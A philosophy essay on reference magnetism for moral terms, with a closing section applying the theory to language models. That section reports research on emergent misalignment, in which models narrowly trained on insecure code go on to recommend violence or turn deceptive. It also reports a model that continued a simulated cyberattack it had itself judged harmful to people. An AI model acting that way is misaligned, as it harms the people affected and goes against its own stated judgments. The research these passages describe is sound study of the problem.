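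None of these experiments measured anything like a usage gap. Participants learned one or two of the alien's verdicts and nothing about its principles, its inferences or its willingness to correct itself. An experiment that varied how many verdicts a community shares with us, while keeping the word's role the same, would better test how far people expect a moral word to keep its referent. For now, the surveys count most strongly against the claim that everyone plainly takes distant communities to be mistaken, which realists have used to argue for very strong reference magnets.

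### Taking a magnet for granted

Dunaway and McPherson have a fallback in case there is no magnet near our use of "good". People may use moral words as though there were one. The Earthling and the twin would then seem to disagree because we wrongly assume that their words both refer to a single elite property.

Jade shows how such an assumption could mislead. Two minerals go by that name, jadeite and nephrite, and jadeite is denser. Before anyone had told them apart, a collector who owned only jadeite and another who owned only nephrite could have weighed their stones and argued about how dense jade is. Each would have been right about the stones he had been calling "jade". Their shared assumption that jade is one kind of stone would have made them think they disagreed.

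With the fallback, magnetism can explain our intuition about the twins whether or not the intuition is correct. This protects magnetism as a theory of reference but doesn't help the realist, who wanted one of the two speakers to be mistaken. The fallback also makes the intuition nearly useless as evidence for a magnet, because we would have the intuition whether or not there was a magnet. And if people do assume there is a magnet, the surveys suggest that they do so less confidently as the other speaker becomes more alien.

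Joshua Gert's neopragmatism doesn't appeal to reference magnets. A neopragmatist explains words by what people use them for, not by a special relation between words and properties that gives words their meaning. Saying that the twins' "good" refers to goodness is then little more than translating it as our "good", which we do because the twins use their word to do what we do with ours. On this view, reference involves neither a pull from an elite property nor a fit with verdicts that the pull could override. But if shared use in this sense is enough, the inverts are also talking about obligation, however they apply the word. Like Golub's view, neopragmatism also gives up explaining co-reference by how the world is divided up.

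### Being wrong without any sign of it

If a magnet does make a distant community refer to what we refer to, we can ask whether the theory leaves anyone able to know what is right. Suppose the diehards' "wrong" refers to the Kantian property. Then, on the made-up figures used earlier, 60 of their 100 settled verdicts are false. They have no way of noticing, because their verdicts fit their principles and their elders agree with them.

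We could be in the same position, because the most elite property near our use of "wrong" may be one that no moral philosopher has thought of, and much of what we condemn may be innocent. Chemists would eventually have corrected an Earth speaker of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water", but it is less clear what would correct our moral mistakes.

The override condition limits how many of our moral verdicts could be false. Suppose the magnet has an eligibility of 0.9 and some gerrymandered property, with an eligibility of 0.1, fits our verdicts perfectly. If we score fit by verdicts alone, our word refers to the magnet only while the share of our verdicts that are false is below w × 0.8, where w is the weight of eligibility. With a weight of 0.1, fewer than 8% of them can be false. With a weight of 0.5 the limit is 40%, and above 1.25 there is no limit. A realist who raises the weight so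 that communities with stranger moral usage count as mistaken therefore also raises the share of her own community's verdicts that could be false. A low weight is little comfort either, since a community that passes the limit escapes error only because its word refers to something else.

People may have true moral opinions without knowing that they are true. In the 2016 paper on risk and in *Reality and Morality*, Dunaway connects reference magnetism with the idea that a belief is knowledge only if it is free from a certain kind of risk of error. A doctor whose thermometer has stuck at 37 degrees doesn't know that her patient's temperature is 37, even if it is, because she could easily have been wrong.

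This idea underlies an objection to realism called the Argument from Risk. We could easily have had somewhat different moral opinions, for example if our grandparents had settled in another country. If "wrong" is semantically stable, as realists want it to be in order to account for disagreement, it would still have referred to wrongness, and some of those opinions would have been false. Our actual moral opinions, even the true ones, therefore seem to be at too much risk of error to count as knowledge. Words like "salad" don't have this problem, because their reference shifts when people apply them differently.

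One reply relies on Dunaway's comparison between "ought" and "charge". "Charge" is a very stable word, and someone taught by a crank might believe that neutrons are charged. Physicists still know that they aren't, because the relevant risk is error from the methods physicists actually use, and the crank's pupil uses different ones. This reply helps someone who has thought carefully about a moral question, compared with someone who merely repeats what her parents said. It helps less where two communities test their principles against cases in the same way and reach different conclusions, as the Earthlings and the twins seem to.

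The realist can also admit that we know less than we think. Almost nobody at all like us could easily have come to believe that torture for fun is permissible, so our belief that it's wrong is at little risk of error. Our opinions about inheritance tax or eating meat are at much greater risk, and it's not absurd to say that even those of us whose opinions are true don't have knowledge.

Stability removes another kind of risk, which Timothy Williamson uses to explain why nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald. A slight change in how other people use "bald" would move the boundary, so someone who is right about a borderline case could easily have said the same words and been wrong. A reference magnet prevents this by keeping a word's reference fixed when other people's usage changes. The Argument from Risk correctly implies that stability makes different opinions dangerous, but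 stability also keeps a shift in usage from making a speaker wrong when she hasn't changed her mind.

These replies assume that we are already close to the truth, and the diehards would assume the same about themselves. The realist can say that all knowledge depends on an assumption of this kind. We know that we have hands, even though a deceived person would be just as confident, and if our moral beliefs are free from the risk of error, they count as knowledge too. But we have stronger grounds for thinking that our eyes work than for thinking that our upbringing gave us true moral beliefs.

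Boyd's account has an advantage here because it includes an epistemic condition. As Väyrynen explains it, "good" refers to goodness only if at least some people, in ordinary circumstances, are fairly good at finding out about goodness and what they say reflects this. A believer in magnets could borrow this condition and hold that a magnet can override a community's usage only if the community has some way of correcting itself towards the magnet. The revisers would then be mistaken about many things but able to discover their mistakes, while the diehards and the inverts would probably not be referring to the magnet at all. The condition gives a reason for limiting override that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about disagreement. Its drawback is that the communities least able to correct their mistakes would no longer count as mistaken.

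Clarke-Doane argues that even if a verdict passes both checks, so that everyone's "ought" refers to the same property and we know a good deal about it, this would not settle what to do. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know everything about what she ought to do and what she "ought-twin" to do, where "ought-twin" refers to the rival property, and still have to decide which to act on. She ought to follow the first, but she ought-twin to follow the second, and even an omniscient expert on meaning couldn't help her by reporting which property English speakers refer to with "ought". Someone may answer that knowing what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if settling is one more fact, it has a twin as well, and if it is a commitment that the visitor makes, then something other than moral knowledge has settled the question. A realist can accept this and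 keep reference magnetism as a theory of what moral words refer to, but she can't expect it to explain why the visitor should care about the property that "ought" refers to.

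## An AI trained on conflicting human moral talk

The communities considered so far were made up of people, or of aliens who argue and blame one another much as people do. A language model learns its moral words differently. It is a neural network trained to continue text, using a huge quantity of writing by people who include utilitarians, Kantians and those who think an insult has to be avenged. When such a model writes "That would be wrong", as it readily does, what does "wrong" refer to?

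Philosophers dispute whether the words of an AI trained on human text refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that they may. A model's inputs are only text, but that text has a history that connects it to the world through the people who wrote it. Someone who knows hardly anything about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him if she belongs to a community that uses the name for him, and perhaps a model can too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that, according to Saul Kripke, borrowing a referent from other speakers requires an intention to defer to them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that training text may connect a model's words with earlier human uses, but objects that this doesn't fully explain what reference is.

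Suppose Mandelkern and Linzen are right. Defenders of moral magnets write about human and alien speakers and don't argue that their theory applies to models, so applying it to one is an inference from the theory.

### Whose usage counts

Anyone who weighs eligibility against use has to decide whose use to weigh. One option is the usage in the pooled training text. Another is the usage developers teach the model afterwards, typically by rewarding answers that fit their guidelines. A third is the model's own dispositions, meaning the verdicts it would give if asked.

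If a model's words refer because of the history of its training text, the pool is the natural choice. Later training, like a strict upbringing, then changes which acts the model calls "wrong" without changing what the word is about. There is some evidence that the moral distinctions themselves come from the text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven models trained only to predict text with seven versions that had received further training. They looked for patterns of internal activity for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and tested the patterns on Reddit posts labelled by people. They detected all five concerns in all seven models without further training, although their criterion for success was only a little better than chance. Further training did not create the patterns, but it strengthened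 the one for care in one model and weakened all five in another.

A developer could object that people talk to a particular model, not to the pool, and that the model's dispositions may fit no community in the training text. Anyone who follows Lewis's method of interpreting a stranger from scratch would start with those dispositions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes this method as a guide for AI. Given all the physical facts about a system, we try to work out what it believes, wants and means.

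Dispositions are a problem because one model can have several sets of them. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 models moral problems in six languages. Native speakers of each language had supplied the answers to one set of problems, so that set needed no translation. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On problems of Chinese origin, they did best in Russian. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separates the language of the question from the language in which the model reasons about it. Between English and Chinese, changing the language of reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, about twice as much as changing the language of the question.

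If dispositions alone determined reference, a model might mean one thing by "wrong" and another by its Chinese equivalent, even though it had never distinguished them. But verdicts are only one part of use, and the reasons that models give vary less. When Farid and colleagues had a second model classify one model's explanations, utilitarian reasoning was most common in five of the six languages, and duty-based reasoning was most common in Hindi. They also traced more than 26,000 responses back to training text and found only about 3% verbatim overlap, so the model was not simply copying moral writing in each language. This is evidence of a shared style of moral reasoning, but not about reference, because the scores measure agreement with annotators, who can be mistaken about morality.

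### A pool that no moral theory fits

Suppose the training text contains verdicts on ten kinds of act, all equally common. Writers who judge acts by their effect on happiness wrote 40% of the text, Kantians 35% and defenders of honour 25%. All three groups agree about one kind of act. On each of the other nine, two groups outvote the third, and each group is outvoted on three.

The happiness property makes all of the first group's verdicts true, and four in ten of everyone else's. That comes to 40% plus 24%, or 64% of the pool. The other candidates in the table, including a patchwork property that follows the majority on each kind of act, also make 64% of the verdicts true.

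| Candidate for "wrong" | Verdicts in the pool that it makes true |
|---|---|
| Happiness property | 64% |
| Kantian property | 61% |
| Honour property | 55% |
| Patchwork of majority verdicts | 70% |

Each of the three theories fits fewer than two thirds of the verdicts. No other property could fit more of the verdicts than the patchwork does, because people disagree about nine of the ten kinds of act, and any property contradicts somebody on each of those nine.

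Conflicting usage makes it easier for reference magnetism to override fit, because disagreement lowers the best fit that any rival property can achieve. Here the Kantian property trails the patchwork by only 0.09 in fit. If their eligibilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the Kantian property overrides the patchwork once the weight of eligibility is above about 0.11. If the training data had come only from the honour writers, the honour property would have fitted perfectly and the Kantian property would have trailed it by 0.6. With an eligibility of 0.4 for the honour property, overriding that gap would take a weight above 1.2.

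The referent is harder to settle when both candidates are magnets. The happiness property fits the pool better than the Kantian property by 0.03, so if the two are equally elite, "wrong" refers to the happiness property whatever the weight. With a weight of 0.5, it refers to the Kantian property only if that property's eligibility is higher by more than 0.06. If the developers had collected slightly different text, with 40% from Kantians and 35% from the happiness writers, the two fit scores would be swapped, and "wrong" would refer to the Kantian property if the candidates were equally elite. It would be strange if what "wrong" refers to depended on which websites a company had copied. A magnet gives the pool one secure referent only if it is much more elite than the candidates from every other moral theory, which is the Uniqueness assumption that Dunaway and McPherson needed for human speakers.

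Counting sentences is also a crude way to measure use. It favours whoever writes most, and it ignores the many arguments in training text in which people take back a verdict. More basically, if the honour writers' word already referred to the honour property and the Kantians' to the Kantian one, the pool would contain two words with one spelling, like the talk of the two jade collectors. The model would have inherited that ambiguity, and averaging the two usages would misdescribe both.

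### What a referent leaves unchanged

Suppose the model's "wrong" refers to the Kantian property, and so to real wrongness. The model still applies the word as it learned to in training. If it always gives the majority's verdict, it is mistaken about three of the ten kinds of act. If it repeats the three groups' verdicts in proportion to their share of the text, 39% of its verdicts are false.

Training does not reduce this error. It adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its predictions of text or to increase the reward its developers give it, and neither process compares the output with the Kantian property. If a philosopher raises the weight of eligibility from 0.2 to 2, more of some models' verdicts will count as mistakes, but every model will go on producing the same sentences. As with the diehards, a stronger magnet allows massive error that nobody detects.

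The realist gains something, since she can say that a model that follows the majority is mistaken and not just using "wrong" to mean something else. But its developers could object to its verdicts and retrain it without settling what its words refer to. And a model whose moral words referred to nothing might still give excellent advice.

This matters for plans to have AI systems learn values from people. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it. A strong magnet would help explain how that is possible, but it wouldn't help anyone find humanity's moral errors or keep a model from learning them.

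Even a model with accurate verdicts might not act on them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often continued a simulated cyberattack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They report this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical paper behind the UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

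This gap between words and conduct matters more on some theories of reference than on others. For Williams, "wrong" refers to wrongness because of the word's role in blaming. If a model's verdicts had little influence on what it did or criticised, the word would have less of a moral role in the model's own dispositions, and Williams's explanation would be harder to apply. This too is an inference, since Williams's account concerns people. The model could still borrow the referent from human writers, for whom the word does have that role.

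### Simple patterns and elite properties

Something in a model does resemble a magnet. Many patterns fit any finite set of examples, and a network tends to settle on some of them more readily than others. A common idealisation is that it settles on the pattern with the lowest value of

errors + b × complexity,

where b is the strength of its bias towards simplicity. This looks much like Lewis's balance between fit with use and eligibility, and if elite properties are the ones with short definitions, it is tempting to treat the two as the same thing.

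The learner's bias helps to cause the model's outputs, including its verdicts on cases that the training text never mentions, whereas eligibility is supposed to help determine whether those verdicts are true. A network could have a strong bias where there is no reference magnet, or a weak bias where there is one.

They also differ in what counts as simple. Lewis measures simplicity against fundamental physics, so the standard is the same for every speaker. For a network, simplicity depends on its design and on what it has already learned. If it was trained on a million angry posts, "the sort of thing that people complain about online" may be simpler for it than "violates the categorical imperative", but that is no reason to think the first property marks a deeper division in the world.

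The network's task, predicting verdicts, also matters. In the example of the ten kinds of act, a network that learned only the Kantian property would get 39% of the verdicts wrong. A network that learned to recognise from the surrounding text which group was writing, and to give that group's verdict, would get them all right. Training on conflicting moral talk therefore rewards a model for learning several moralities and how to tell their adherents apart, but gives it no particular push towards identifying which morality is correct.

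### Moral patterns inside models

Whether models have a shared moral pattern is partly an empirical question. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a simple detector for each of six moral concerns, which were liberty and the five that Yu and colleagues studied. Each detector learned to distinguish sentences about its concern from neutral sentences of matching length, structure and topic. Each detector corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts.

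So part of what the model has learned is common to all six concerns, and a good deal is specific to each. The common part is the most direct evidence here of a shared moral pattern, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that it might reflect how emotionally charged the sentences are rather than their moral content. Reblitz-Richardson also looked for a division that moral psychologists have proposed, between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups together, and found no sign of it. However, the test could not have reached the usual standard of significance, because there were only ten ways of splitting the six concerns. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which crosses the proposed division. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects the statistics of the training text. We would expect that from a learner's bias, whether or not any moral property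 is elite.

Yu and colleagues also added the pattern for a moral concern to a model's activity while it answered a questionnaire. The model's answers moved steadily in the expected direction in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The patterns therefore influence what models say about morality rather than merely accompanying it.

None of this shows what "wrong" refers to. If a network were trained entirely on the diehards' writings, researchers could find a direction for disgrace in it, show that the direction was distinct from those for weather and trade, and change the network's verdicts by adding more of it. They would get the same kind of results whether the diehards' "wrong" referred to the honour property, the Kantian property or nothing. To tell these possibilities apart, they would have to know how elite the candidate properties are and how much eliteness counts, and no detector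 measures either.

Chalmers describes a related limit. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition might be a goal, a belief or a supposition. So finding a moral concept inside a model doesn't show what attitude, if any, the model has toward it.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

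The most striking sign of a shared pattern came when Jan Betley and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it occurred in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course.

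Nadaf's experiment suggests that the pattern that spread concerns what kind of person is speaking, which would be useful to a model learning from conflicting moral talk. A realist might hope instead that the network had discovered goodness, so that training it to do one bad thing turned it against the whole property. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious, and recorded the difference in its activity. Blocking that difference throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the recorded difference to the model before harmful training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, Nadaf tested only one model, and blocking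 the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, which makes the drop to zero less surprising.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how close 822 questions were to the harmful training examples in a model's internal activity before that training. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers afterward, with the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaging −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from models after training. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

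If a single moral property were at work in all these cases, the results should not depend so much on whether the bad advice is written as conversation or as code. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because Nadaf extracted a pattern from a model before it was misaligned, while Li and colleagues extracted theirs afterwards. Both fit the view that the similarities a network already represents determine how it generalizes from new training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before narrow training predicts how well it behaves on particular questions afterwards.

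The largest comparison suggests that models go wrong in different ways rather than simply becoming bad. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 data sets and used 3,202 test items to check for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. On a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another. (The first figure may be low because the training method left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.) Among pairs of trained models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

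These models are therefore poor examples of the inverts, who reversed every verdict. A model may have become much more deceptive but hardly more flattering. Also, the studies measure conduct, so their results would be the same whichever theory of reference is true. A model that starts to recommend crimes may still use "crime" and "wrong" to refer to the same things as before.

An experiment with two bodies of text could separate a learner's bias from moral eliteness. Researchers could train one network on ordinary writing and another on writing from an honour culture, then teach each to do one thing its own text condemns. If the second network's misconduct spread to other disgraceful acts but not to cruel ones, the pattern would follow the text. If misconduct spread to cruelty in both networks, that would be some evidence that cruelty is easy to learn whatever people say about it. We would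 still need a reason to think that whatever is easy to learn is easy to refer to.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, discussed in AI safety research, could supply part of such a reason. It holds, roughly, that certain concepts summarise the world well, so many different kinds of learner will arrive at them. According to AISafety.info's *what is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, alignment would be much simpler if the hypothesis were true, because a very powerful AI would think in concepts that humans can understand. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the opposite extreme, in which human concepts can't be faithfully translated into an AI's internal ones at all. In that case, full alignment with human values is impossible.

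Natural abstractions plainly resemble elite properties. In the discussion under *the ai control problem in a wider intellectual context*, a participant new to natural abstractions writes that the idea resembles reference magnetism, and suspects that a good account of natural abstractions will involve reference magnetism. The comment doesn't mention moral words, so applying it to them is again an inference.

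Natural abstractions are meant to explain why learners come to agree, while moral realists want magnets for cases where people keep disagreeing. If wrongness were an abstraction that every capable learner reached, the Earthlings and the twins would presumably reach it too, and a theory like Boyd's could explain their co-reference without a magnet. If they don't, either wrongness isn't a natural abstraction or having the concept isn't enough to make people apply their word to it.

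The hypothesis could also hold for too many moral concepts. Happiness, honour, fairness and self-interest all help to predict what people do, so a capable learner would probably acquire all of them. Such an AI would understand the utilitarian, the Kantian and the diehard, but having all their concepts would not determine which one its word "wrong" referred to, much less which one it would act on.
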